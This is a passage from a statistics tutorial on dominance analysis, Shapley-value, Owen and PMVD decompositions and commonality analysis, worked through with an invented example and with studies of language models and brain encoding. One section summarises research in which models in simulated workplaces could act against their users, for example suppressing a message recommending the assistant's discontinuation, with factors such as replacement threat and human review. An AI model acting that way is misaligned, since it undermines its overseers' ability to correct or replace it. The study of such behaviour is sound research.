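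Budescu stressed that the ranking depends on having the right predictors in the regression. The three levels of dominance depend on this choice in different ways. If X completely dominates Z, removing some other predictor can't undo it, because X already contributes more than Z in every comparison that remains, but adding a predictor can. B completely dominates C when they are the only two predictors, but adding A makes the pair undecided. A claim of complete dominance therefore holds only among the predictors that the researchers thought to measure.

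The most consequential objection is to using the ranking to choose interventions. *A Primer on Dominance Analysis* suggests that ranking predictors lets researchers identify the most promising targets, but rightly warns a few pages later that the method doesn't make results causal. The suggestion is wrong even when the causal diagram is known. In the earlier diagram, with C left out, the data (B) affect behaviour both directly and through the activations (A). A dominates B (.360 to .303), but B has the larger total effect on harmful answers (.55 to .42), so the lab would get more from a one-standard-deviation change in B than in A. If A were merely a by-product, it would dominate B by the same margin, but changing it would have no effect on harmful answers.

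Budescu defined dominance by usefulness in prediction, and Luchman describes general dominance as a comparison of predictive usefulness. Defenders can therefore argue that the method was never meant to show what would happen if a predictor were changed. That defence holds for the method, but the criticism still applies to researchers who use dominance analysis to choose what to change.

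## Shapley-value decomposition by averaging over orders

The two analysts could end their dispute by averaging their results. The internal shift (A) explains .360 of the variance when it enters first and .091 when it enters second, an average of .225. The data measure (B) averages .168, and the two averages add up to the joint R² of .393. With more predictors, the analyst runs the hierarchical regression in every possible order and averages each predictor's ΔR². This average is the predictor's Shapley share, also called LMG after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in a 1980 statistics textbook.

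### The formula

There are p! orders of p predictors. If Pre_π(X) is the set of predictors that enter before X in order π, then X's Shapley share is

$$\phi_X = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{\pi} \Delta R^2\big(X \mid \text{Pre}_\pi(X)\big).$$

In the six orders of the invented example, A's increments are .360, .360, .091, .120, .282 and .120, which average .222. B's average is .134 and C's is .087. The three averages sum to the total R² of .443 because the increments in each order sum to that total.

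Many of these orders repeat the same comparison, since ΔR² depends on which predictors are already in the regression and not on how they were arranged. If S contains s predictors, there are s! ways to arrange them before X and (p − s − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. Collecting the repeats gives the subset formula:

$$\phi_X = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{X\}} \frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!}\; \Delta R^2(X \mid S).$$

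With three predictors, the weights are 1/3 for entering first, 1/6 for entering after each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for entering last. A's Shapley value is .360/3 + .091/6 + .282/6 + .120/3, or .222 again.

The weight in this formula is 1 divided by the product of p and the number of subsets of size s that leave out X. General dominance uses the same weight, so the two measures are equal. Chang and Chen (2025) treat them as one measure in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*.

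Grömping works out how averaging divides the three terms of the explained variance between two predictors. Each predictor gets its own squared coefficient and half of the joint term. Some credit then moves from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the other, and the amount grows with the correlation between them. A's share is .178 + .075 − .028, and B's is .065 + .075 + .028. If the correlation approached 1, the two shares would become equal.

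### The axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In a regression, the predictors are the players and R² is the winnings. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, defend the Shapley share by the conditions it satisfies:

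- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the R² of the full regression.
- **Monotonicity.** If a predictor's ΔR² is at least as large in one dataset as in another for every subset of the other predictors, its share is at least as large too.
- **Equal treatment.** If swapping one predictor for another never changes the R² of any subset, the two get the same share.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three, by a theorem they credit to Young. First-in and last-in R² both violate efficiency, since in the example they add up to .82 and .17 respectively instead of .443. A single entry order satisfies efficiency and monotonicity but violates equal treatment, because it gives all the credit to whichever of two identical predictors enters first.

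The theorem is persuasive only to the extent that its conditions are. Efficiency assumes that all of R² belongs to individual predictors, so an analyst who thinks shared variance belongs to no one predictor has no reason to accept it. The conditions also don't concern causes. Huettner and Sunder acknowledge that the method doesn't identify causal mechanisms when predictors are correlated, because it assumes that every subset of predictors is informative.

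### How several fields found the same method

Coleman finds a possible forerunner in a 1930 paper by Dunlap and Cureton, who applied a method for tracing causal paths to every possible path in a linear regression. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold's version attracted little notice, probably because it took too much computing and, as Grömping adds, had no justification beyond seeming reasonable. The statistician William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, although he mainly recommended a variant whose shares don't add up to R². Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other kinds of regression in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning", and a year later Stufken pointed out that their method was the Shapley value. Budescu's dominance analysis gave the same numbers in 1993, and Lipovetsky and Conklin derived them again in 2001, starting from game theory.

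Grömping then wrote a package for the statistical language R, and her 2007 article compared the properties of the method and its main rival. The package's home page, BHT Berlin's *relaimpo*, lists "Shapley value regression" and "dominance analysis" among the method's other names. Two papers may therefore use different names for the same calculation.

### Strategic and non-strategic causes of misbehaviour

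A Shapley split between two groups of predictors needs only four regressions. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used such a split to investigate how much language models' misbehaviour depends on strategic considerations. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

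The researchers varied 12 factors in these environments. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goals conflicted with the humans'
- whether it faced replacement or restriction
- whether humans would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning was private

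The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. The researchers randomised each factor independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models. About 21% of the samples showed the unsanctioned behaviour.

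Because the outcome is yes or no, they fitted logistic regressions to each model's data. They write A for the log-likelihood with only the strategic factors, B with only the non-strategic factors, C with all 12 and D with none. These letters are unrelated to the predictors in the invented example. They then subtract D from each of the others to get the gains A′, B′ and C′. The subtraction matters because, as Acemoglu and colleagues show, Shapley shares of a raw log-likelihood add up to the gain over the empty model, not to the log-likelihood.

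Two groups can enter in two orders. If the strategic factors enter first, they add A′. If they enter second, they add C′ − B′. The Shapley share is the average of these increments, and dividing it by the total gain turns it into a fraction:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[A' + (C' - B')\right]}{C'} = \frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'}.$$

Järviniemi and colleagues report this fraction for 17 of the 23 models. They left out the other six because the data were so limited that the results would mostly have reflected the statistical method's assumptions. Overall, strategic factors contributed slightly more than half of what the factors explained, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The fraction showed no clear trend with model capability.

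Järviniemi and colleagues also report a flaw in the measure. The strategic factors have 19 possible values between them and the non-strategic factors have 34. Each value has its own coefficient, so the non-strategic group has more room to fit noise. The researchers noticed this late and chose not to refit the regressions. They expect a correction to raise the strategic fraction slightly, with the largest effect on models whose behaviour the factors explain least.

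Averaging over the two orders probably made little difference here, because the researchers varied the factors independently. Other choices matter more, such as giving the model a stated goal in 89% of samples. In a linear regression, the variance that a yes/no factor explains is proportional to the share of yeses times the share of noes, so a stated goal with the same effect would explain about two and a half times as much variance if half the samples had one. The researchers acknowledge that no sampling distribution is the natural one.

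The results also depend on which environments are included. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four environments where the behaviour was most open to an innocent explanation. In one of these, a user asks the model to email a colleague to oppose a purchase, and models often asked for confirmation instead of sending the email. Most models' results barely changed, but strategic factors became substantially less influential in the more capable half of the models.

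The fraction also describes only the behaviour that the regression explains. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers estimated how well a perfect predictor could do. A regression with extra factors specific to each environment did about half as well on average, and a regression with only the standard 12 factors often did much worse than that.

### What drives a simulated survey answer

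*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) splits R² among 31 predictors. Companies now ask language models to answer surveys as an invented person, or persona. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the respondent's own.

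They predicted each set of answers from the 31 attributes by ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to keep them stable when there are many. There are about 8 × 10³³ orders of 31 attributes, so they averaged each attribute's increments over a random sample of orders. They then added up the shares within three blocks:

| Whose answers | R² | Country | Circumstances | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
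| Real people | .192 | 32.3% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .695 | 13.8% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | .731 | 8.9% | 21.2% | 69.9% |

The persona predicts the models' answers far better than it predicts the real person's. The models also rely heavily on whichever value is closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62.4% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 24.9% in people's answers, where country mattered more.

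Country's percentage for Gemini is less than half its percentage for people, but country accounts for more variation in Gemini's answers because Gemini's total is so much larger. Suchecki and Florès put all three sources on one scale, the variance of the human answers, where country contributes .087 for Gemini and .060 for people.

Averaging over entry orders does not correct for any effect of the order of information in the prompt. The values always came last in the persona, directly before the question, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

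They also tested the shares by intervention. For each question, they withheld the three attributes with the largest Shapley shares and asked GPT-5-mini again, using 1,000 of the personas. The variation that the persona explained fell from .427 to .230 (in units of human variance) when they deleted the attributes, and to .219 when they marked them "not recorded", a loss of 46–49%. In the main study, the same attributes' contributions add up to about 62% of what the persona explained, so the shares overstated the loss, although the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

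Part of the reason is that GPT-5-mini relied more on the other 28 attributes when the researchers withheld the three from its personas. When they gave the model full personas and dropped the three attributes only from the regression, the other 28 explained .184. When they withheld the three from the model itself, the same 28 explained .230. No decomposition of the original answers could have shown this change, because removing a predictor from a regression doesn't change the answers.

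### Credit for a predictor that adds almost nothing

In the invented example, B gets a share of .134 although it adds only .002 after A and C. Grömping discusses the extreme case, a predictor whose coefficient in the full regression is zero. Such a predictor deserves credit if it affects the outcome entirely through the other predictors, but not if it is only a by-product of another predictor.

B's Shapley share of .134 is not the correct answer under either causal reading. If B were the origin of everything else in the diagram and there were no other confounding, the variance due to B would be its first-in R² of .303; if B were a by-product, it would be zero. For someone who already measures A and C and only wants to predict, the relevant figure is .002. Grömping still sees the Shapley share's tendency to even out credit as a sensible precaution when nobody knows which causal reading is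 right.

### Adding a copy of a predictor

Analysts who average over orders no longer have to choose an order, but they still have to choose the predictors. Suppose they include only A and B, whose shares are .225 and .168. Someone then adds a second data measure that is an exact copy of B. The copy adds no information, so the total R² stays at .393.

| Predictors | A | B | Copy of B | B and copy together |
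|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | .225 | .168 | – | .168 |
| A, B and a copy of B | .180 | .106 | .106 | .213 |
| A, with B and its copy as one group | .225 | .084 | .084 | .168 |

The internal shift (A) explains more than the data (B) until a copy of B is added, after which the combined share of the data is larger. A now enters first in a third of the orders instead of half, so it is credited with the shared variance less often. As more copies were added, A's share would fall towards .091, its value when entered last. Ranking the predictors individually would give a different result, because each copy has a smaller share than B had alone.

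Nobody would knowingly include an exact copy of a predictor, but near-copies are common. For example, two of the scores that Chen and colleagues used to forecast misbehaviour correlate at .97.

The remedy is to treat B and its copy as one group. The Owen value, a generalisation of the Shapley value, averages only over orders in which a group's members enter consecutively. This excludes the two orders in which A enters between B and its copy. A then enters first in two of the four remaining orders, which restores the original shares. Huettner and Sunder show that a group's total always equals the Shapley share the group would get as a single predictor. An analyst who doesn't need to divide the credit within groups can therefore calculate ordinary Shapley values for the groups.

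Indicators for the categories of a single variable also need to be grouped. Huettner and Sunder use 31 regressors to analyse the wages of 850 German men, and 14 of these are yes/no indicators for the region where a man lives. The indicators only make sense together, so they form one group, which accounts for 16.2% of R². Education and cognitive ability form another group, which accounts for 33.2%.

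Analysts have to choose groups for reasons outside the regression, and the choice can change the shares even when no predictor is a copy of another. In the full example, B and C both describe the training, while A describes the model's internal state. Adding the ordinary shares of B and C gives .221 for training, almost the same as A's .222 for the internal state. Grouping B and C before averaging gives .203 for training and .240 for the internal state.

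The persona study added up ordinary shares, so its blocks are open to the same objection. Country is a single attribute, and at least one of the 21 values attributes usually enters before it. Among real people, values received 37% and country 32%, but that ranking could easily reverse if each block entered as a group. The contrast between people and models is safer, because the researchers used the same personas and 31 attributes for both.

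### Unequal weights for the orders

The Shapley share gives every order the same weight. Proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which Barry Feldman proposed in 2005, gives more weight to orders that reach the full R² quickly. For each order, the analyst notes how much of the final R² is still missing after each step except the last, multiplies these amounts together and takes the reciprocal:

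$$w(\pi) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{p-1} \frac{1}{R^2(P) - R^2(\text{first } i \text{ predictors in } \pi)}.$$

In the example, .083 is still missing after A enters, and only .002 is missing after both A and C enter. The order A, C, B therefore gets 74% of the weight, and C, A, B gets 22%. B enters last in both orders, so its share falls to .009.

Feldman designed the weights so that a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero. That suits an analyst who considers B a by-product or cares only about prediction, but B would get no credit if it caused harm entirely through A and C. Huettner and Sunder also note that the rule behind PMVD violates monotonicity. Grömping recommends PMVD only to analysts who insist that a predictor with a zero coefficient get a zero share. For years, patents restricted its use in the United States, but they had lapsed by 2016, according to BHT Berlin's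 page.

An analyst who knows something about the causes can instead discard the orders that contradict that knowledge. The training data exist before the activations that result from them, so B should enter before A. If C's place is unknown, three orders remain, and averaging over them gives B .256 and A .110. If the analyst got the causal direction wrong and kept only the orders with A before B, B would get .012 and A .334. B's ordinary Shapley share, .134, is halfway between .256 and .012. Weighting all the orders equally in effect treats the two directions as equally likely, even though the timing rules one of them out.

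| Weighting of the six orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Shapley share) | .222 | .134 | .087 |
| B and C grouped (Owen value) | .240 | .125 | .078 |
| Data-dependent (PMVD) | .337 | .009 | .097 |
| Only orders with B before A | .110 | .256 | .077 |
| Only orders with A before B | .334 | .012 | .097 |

Every row adds up to .443, apart from rounding. A single fixed order is the extreme case, in which one order has all the weight. Averaging over all orders keeps the result from depending on any one of them, but the analyst still has to defend the weights.

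### Large numbers of predictors

The subset formula needs as many regressions as dominance analysis does. Sampling orders at random, as Suchecki and Florès did, avoids running them all. The increments in each sampled order add up to R², so their averages do too. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If A's increments varied as much in a larger problem as they do in the example, 1,000 random orders would normally give an estimate of its share within .007 of the exact value.

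Relative weights, which the psychologist Jeff Johnson introduced in 2000, approximate the Shapley shares and are faster to compute. The analyst replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to the originals as possible. Because the stand-ins are uncorrelated, each one's squared correlation with the outcome is its share of R², whatever the order of entry. The analyst then divides each stand-in's share among the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with it. In the example, this gives .230 for A, .122 for B and .092 for C, close to the Shapley shares of .222, .134 and .087.

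The approximation is exact with two predictors. Chang and Chen tested it on simulated data with three to ten predictors, using Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two methods agreed on the predictors' ranking. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged .94 with three predictors and .88 with ten. The approximation was worse when all the predictors strongly reflected one common dimension. The relative weights are then too close to their average, which understates the strongest predictors and overstates the weakest. Researchers who use relative weights for a set of overlapping activation measures could therefore conclude that the measures matter about equally when they don't.

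For gradient-boosted trees, which make predictions by adding up many small decision trees, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, provide software that calculates an exact Shapley split of R² without sampling. Most Shapley tools for such models divide up individual predictions, and averaging the sizes of those attributions doesn't produce shares of R². Jiang and colleagues start from the squared error of each prediction. Expanding the square splits predictor j's contribution into two parts:

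$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{SS_{\text{total}}} \sum_i \left(2\,y_i\,T_{1,ij} - T_{2,ij}\right),$$

where y_i is the outcome for case i, T₁ is the predictor's Shapley value for the prediction and T₂ is its Shapley value for the squared prediction. Existing algorithms calculate T₁ quickly, and the new one calculates T₂ by going through pairs of a tree's end points instead of all subsets of predictors. Since each boosted tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, the software can process them one at a time.

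The result measures something slightly different from the Shapley share of a linear regression. To leave a predictor out, the software keeps the trained trees and averages the two branches wherever they split on that predictor, rather than training a new model. If the trained trees never split on B because A and C had made it redundant, B's share would be zero, whereas refitting a regression for every subset gives it .134.

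## Commonality analysis of unique and shared variance

A's Shapley share of .222 includes credit for variation that B or C could explain equally well. Commonality analysis keeps that variation separate instead of dividing it up. It splits R² into one part for each predictor alone and one for each combination of two or more. The size of each part is its commonality coefficient. With p predictors there are 2^p − 1 parts, one for each non-empty subset of predictors.

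The method comes from American education research in the late 1960s. Alexander Mood, a co-author of the Coleman Report, and George Mayeske, who led later analyses of its data, wanted to know how much of the explained variation they could attribute to family background and how much to schools. Ray‐Mukherjee and colleagues later recommended the method to ecologists as a follow-up to ordinary multiple regression, partly because it identifies suppression as well as overlap.

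### The formulas

Two predictors give three parts. The unique parts are the last-in R²s:

$$U_A = R^2(AB) - R^2(B), \qquad U_B = R^2(AB) - R^2(A).$$

The rest of the joint R² is shared:

$$C_{AB} = R^2(AB) - U_A - U_B = R^2(A) + R^2(B) - R^2(AB).$$

In the two analysts' regressions, the internal shift alone explains .091 of the variance, the data measure alone explains .033, and the two share .269. Each predictor's contribution falls by that shared amount when it is entered second. So the analysts disagree only about the shared 27%, which each credited to the predictor they entered first.

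With three predictors, it helps to ask what a regression misses. A regression on some of the predictors picks up every part that involves at least one of them, so it misses only the parts that belong entirely to the predictors left out. A regression on B and C misses just A's unique part, which gives U_A = R²(ABC) − R²(BC). A regression on C alone misses three parts:

$$R^2(ABC) - R^2(C) = U_A + U_B + C_{AB}.$$

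Substituting the formulas for the two unique parts and rearranging gives the part that A and B share with each other but not with C:

$$C_{AB} = R^2(AC) + R^2(BC) - R^2(C) - R^2(ABC).$$

Swapping the letters gives the other two pairs. Subtracting these six parts from the total leaves the part common to all three:

$$C_{ABC} = R^2(A) + R^2(B) + R^2(C) - R^2(AB) - R^2(AC) - R^2(BC) + R^2(ABC).$$

For any number of predictors, the part belonging to a combination T is

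$$C_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|S|+1}\, R^2\big(S \cup (P \setminus T)\big),$$

where P is the full set of predictors and the R² of an empty regression is zero. The all-subsets table therefore contains everything the method needs. In the invented example, the seven parts are:

| Part | Size | Involves A | Involves B | Involves C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | .120 | .120 | | |
| B only | .002 | | .002 | |
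| C only | .050 | | | .050 |
| A and B | .162 | .162 | .162 | |
| A and C | −.029 | −.029 | | −.029 |
| B and C | .031 | | .031 | .031 |
| A, B and C | .108 | .108 | .108 | .108 |
| Sum | .443 | .360 | .303 | .160 |

The parts that involve A add up to its first-in R² of .360, apart from rounding. The same is true of B and C and their own first-in R² values. So A's first-in and last-in R² differ by the sum of the three shared parts that involve A.

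### Who gets the shared variance

An analyst can recover the results of the earlier methods from these seven parts. Hierarchical regression assigns the first predictor every part that involves it, then assigns each later predictor the remaining parts that involve it. If the order is A, B, C, then A gets .360, B gets .002 + .031 and C gets .050. The Shapley share divides each shared part equally among the predictors that share it, so A gets .120 + .162/2 − .029/2 + .108/3, or .222.

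Commonality analysis doesn't assign the shared parts to any one predictor, so it doesn't identify the most important predictor overall. In the example, the shared parts add up to .271, or 61% of the variance the regression explains. A has the largest unique part, but ranking the predictors by their unique parts is the same as ranking them by last-in R². The method is therefore less useful for picking one predictor than for checking whether the data can separate the predictors, which in this example they mostly can't.

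As with the increments, the two analysts' shared variance of .269 would be the same whether the data caused the internal shift or a hidden common cause produced all three correlations. Calling variance shared therefore does not mean that the predictors cause it together.

### Negative parts

A share of −.029 looks like a mistake, since no predictor can explain less than nothing. Rearranging the formula for the part common to A and C shows where it comes from:

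$$C_{AC} = \Delta R^2(A \mid B) - \Delta R^2(A \mid B, C) = .091 - .120 = -.029.$$

The coefficient is the amount by which A's increment falls when C joins B in the regression. Here it is negative because A adds more once C is included, which is suppression. Normally it would be positive, because C would account for some of the variance A could explain. C also adds more once A is included, with an increment of .050 after A and B compared with .021 after B alone.

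This happens because A and C, which have an overall correlation of .20, correlate at about −.24 among models with equally harmful training data. Among such models, those with a larger internal shift tend to have had less training. Less training goes with a smaller rise in harmful answers, so leaving training out of the regression hides some of A's relation to the outcome.

The −.029 is easiest to read with its sign reversed, as the amount by which A and C together raise R² beyond the sum of their separate contributions once B is in the regression. Adding only A would raise R² by .091 and adding only C would raise it by .021, for a total of .111. Adding both raises it by .141, about .03 more.

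Researchers often draw commonality coefficients as a Venn diagram, with a circle for each predictor and a region for each coefficient. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how well audio and semantic features predict brain activity, presents its results this way. A diagram with two circles works whenever the separate R²s add up to at least the joint R². In the invented example, though, the region where A and C overlap outside B would need an area of −.029, which is impossible. Leaving it blank would make A's circle .389 instead of .360. A table, or a bar chart with a bar below zero, can show the negative coefficient.

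A positive part doesn't rule out suppression, because each shared part is a net figure. If A and C were the only predictors, their shared part would be .078, and nothing would hint at suppression. It appears only when B is in the regression. (Negative parts can also arise when researchers score predictions on new data, which has nothing to do with suppression.)

### Phrases with "up"

Some researchers define suppression by the sign of a coefficient instead of a gain in R². In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) investigated whether language models store common phrases such as "pick up" as units. They trained a classifier to recognise a model's internal representation of "up" as an ordinary preposition, then applied it to "up" after a verb. A lower score meant that the representation was less like that of the ordinary preposition. In all four text models,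 scores were lower for frequent phrases and for predictable ones, in which the verb made "up" likely.

The sign problem arose in an extra check on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, using a classifier that had also learned the "up" sound inside words such as "couple". In Whisper's decoder, the half that produces the text, the coefficient for frequency was −.09 when the regression left out predictability and .05 when it was included. Houghton and colleagues attributed the change to suppression.

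As in the earlier two-predictor example, this can happen when the correlation between the predictors exceeds the ratio of the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome to the stronger one's. In the decoder, the predictors correlated at .31 and the ratio was .17. The variance inflation factor, a standard check for correlated predictors, was 1.10, too low to raise concern. It depends only on the predictors' correlations with each other, so it can't detect this problem.

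Three of the ten comparisons that Houghton and colleagues checked crossed the threshold. For each, they compared the joint regression with separate regressions on frequency and predictability. They kept the label "suppression" only for the decoder, the one case where the direction of frequency's effect differed between the joint regression and the regression on frequency alone.

Commonality analysis would classify these cases differently. A rough calculation from the published correlations, ignoring the other terms in the regressions, suggests that frequency explains about .05% of the variation in the decoder's scores when it enters first and .03% after predictability. Its coefficient changes sign, but its contribution shrinks, so the shared part is slightly positive. With ρ as the ratio above, the shared part turns negative only when the correlation between the predictors exceeds

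$$\frac{2\rho}{1 + \rho^2},$$

which is .33 here.

In Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound, frequency's coefficient rose from .09 alone to .19 in the joint regression. Houghton and colleagues see no suppression there because both coefficients are positive. But frequency and predictability together explain about .25% of the variation, while their separate R²s add up to only .18%. The shared part is therefore negative, which makes this the case that fits the definition of suppression as a gain in contribution.

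The evidence for the decoder's change of sign is also weak, because the 95% intervals for both coefficients include zero. Houghton and colleagues dismiss another of the three cases for much the same reason. The check is still worth doing, because it takes one extra regression per predictor and lets readers who see both sets of coefficients spot a reversal they would miss in the joint regression alone.

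### Predicting brain activity

Researchers who work with language models mostly use commonality analysis under the name variance partitioning, and they apply it to brain activity rather than model behaviour. They record people's brain activity during a story, run the same story through a language model, and use the model's activations to predict the recordings. A large unique part for the activations means that they carry information about the brain that the rival predictors lack, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one answer instead of another.

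The features in these studies enter the regression in sets, sometimes thousands at a time. Two sets require only three regressions, one for each set and one for both together. Researchers usually fit these with ridge regression and score the predictions on held-out recordings.

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used the method to find out how much of one model's success at predicting the brain comes from word meaning. The model was LLaMA2-7B. The rival set of features, called SCRIBE, rates each word in context on 65 properties, such as colour, motion and how social it is. Seven people listened to autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The researchers fitted the regressions to nine stories and tested them on another, using the squared correlation between predicted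 and actual activity as their R². Across the whole brain, the averages were:

| Regression or part | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | .039 |
| SCRIBE alone | .028 |
| Both | .039 |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | .011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | .0007 |
| Shared | .028 |

The shared variance is 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explains and 98% of what SCRIBE explains. A hierarchical regression on the same data could have made either predictor look stronger, depending on which was entered first. With SCRIBE first, the increments would be .028 for SCRIBE and .011 for LLaMA2-7B. With LLaMA2-7B first, SCRIBE would add almost nothing. Reporting the shared variance and each predictor's unique variance avoids having to choose an order.

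SCRIBE's unique part is tiny, but it was positive in all seven people. Kolling and Toneva point out that LLaMA2-7B's unique part may partly reflect memory for context, because the model had access to at least 256 preceding words, while SCRIBE's ratings used a window of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Part of the shared .028 could reflect the pace of speech instead of meaning, because the regressions had no separate measure of how many words the speaker said in each interval, and both sets of features probably carry some of that information.

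The study also shows how overlap among properties makes each one look unimportant. Removing any one of the 65 properties reduced the shared part by about 3% at most. For the 20 properties with the largest effects, the separate reductions added up to 17%, but removing all 20 together reduced the shared part by 27%. When the researchers removed only one property, others correlated with it made up for some of the loss.

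### Simple confounds

The worry about the pace of speech is serious in this field. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets behind an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and others. That paper compared 43 models and reported that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best, accounting for all the explainable variance in one dataset. It also found that models better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, and that even untrained models did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two findings as evidence that the brain works by prediction.

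Part of the trouble was that they had assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Brain recordings close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the words. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that encoded only which items were close in time, and with this kind of split it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the dummy model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

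They then used variance partitioning to test what was left. The simple predictors were each item's position in the passage, sentence or story and the rate of words, plus, in one dataset, word embeddings that ignore context. The share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that these could account for is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2(\text{simple} + \text{GPT2-XL}) - R^2(\text{simple})}{R^2(\text{GPT2-XL})},$$

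which is the shared part divided by GPT2-XL's first-in R². It came to over 85% in one dataset, over 80% in another and nearly 100% in the third. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% in every dataset.

Several of the earlier claims did not hold up. Among models that use context, those better at next-word prediction did not reliably predict brain activity better. GPT-style models lost their consistent advantage over other designs, and the success of untrained models was no longer evidence that their architecture is brain-like. However, models that use context still predicted brain activity better than embeddings that ignore it.

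Ω assigns all the shared variance to the simple predictors, as entering them first would, so it doesn't prove that the shared variance is spurious. A sentence's position in a passage may correlate with its content. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that in two of the datasets, they can't tell whether position is a proxy for linguistic content, the brain's own tracking of position, or both.

*Open reviews* (2025), which includes a detailed review of the preprint, agreed that the errors undermined core results but warned against generalising to the whole field. It pointed to larger studies that had found the link with next-word prediction, and to many fMRI studies that already controlled for word rate. The published version limits its conclusions to the three datasets and notes that evidence from elsewhere on balance favours a link.

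### Controls for sound

Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, included such controls. They predicted fMRI recordings from 147 people listening to stories, using attribution scores from GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 instead of activations. These scores measure how much each word contributes to a model's prediction of the next one.

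Their baseline had 130 features: the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, its loudness and the word rate. The variance unique to attribution was the R² of the joint regression minus the R² of the baseline. It was significant in the auditory cortex and in regions that handle more abstract aspects of language, so the attribution scores contain more than the sound and pace of the speech. But the baseline didn't include position in the story, one of the simple predictors that did well for Hadidi and colleagues. Rahimi and colleagues also didn't repeat the test for each layer of the models. Their scores for the final layer are close to a word count, so the baseline would probably explain most of what those scores explain.

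Speech models show a similar pattern. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, recorded brain activity from electrodes implanted in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. Six sets of familiar features, from the sound spectrum to grammar and meaning, also explained over 95% of the variance in brain activity that the speech models' earliest layers explained, and over 75% of what the latest layers explained.

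Shimizu and colleagues also asked whether speech models carry information about meaning that matters to the brain and isn't just sound or grammar, which requires a three-way split of the variance. They measured how much the semantic features added to all the other familiar features, then how much that increment fell when a speech model's activations joined the regression. The drop is the variance shared by the semantic features and the speech model's activations but not by the other features. In a brain region involved in word meaning, it was significantly above zero, and its share of the semantic increment grew with model size. They could answer their question with this one part of the variance, without interpreting the other six.

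### Subtraction and orthogonalisation

All these studies calculate unique variance by subtracting one R² from another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared subtraction with orthogonalisation, which removes the overlap between sets of features before measuring what they explain. They gave LLaMA3-70B written descriptions of objects and used its activations to predict fMRI responses in three people who had looked at 8,740 images of 720 kinds of object. The other predictors included word embeddings and 66 features derived from people's judgements of which objects are alike.

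The activations and the human-derived features shared a substantial part of the explained variance, mainly in higher-level visual areas. The activations uniquely explained a modest part there, while the human-derived features uniquely explained more in early visual areas, which respond to properties such as colour and texture. The word embeddings explained little that the activations didn't. Orthogonalisation gave qualitatively similar results.

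In ordinary regression, the two ways of calculating a predictor's unique part must give the same result. In the two-predictor example, B residualised on A explains .033 of the outcome's variance, which is also B's last-in R². Ridge regression and scoring on new data can break this equality, so the agreement that Xu and colleagues found is some reassurance about the estimates. It doesn't rule out a confound, which would distort both calculations in much the same way.

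### Too many parts

The standard objection to commonality analysis is that the number of parts grows quickly with the number of predictors. Four predictors produce 15 parts and ten produce 1,023. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022) calls the method intractable for more than a few sets of features. Dominance analysis and the Shapley share need just as many regressions, but they condense the results into a few numbers per predictor, while a full commonality analysis produces as many results as regressions.

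The parts also become harder to put into words. In the invented example, the .108 common to all three predictors is the overlap between A and B (.269) minus the overlap that remains after C is entered (.162). If it were negative, A and B would overlap more after C entered the regression, which is hard to translate into a statement about fine-tuned models. With four predictors, the part common to all of them is a difference between two such differences.

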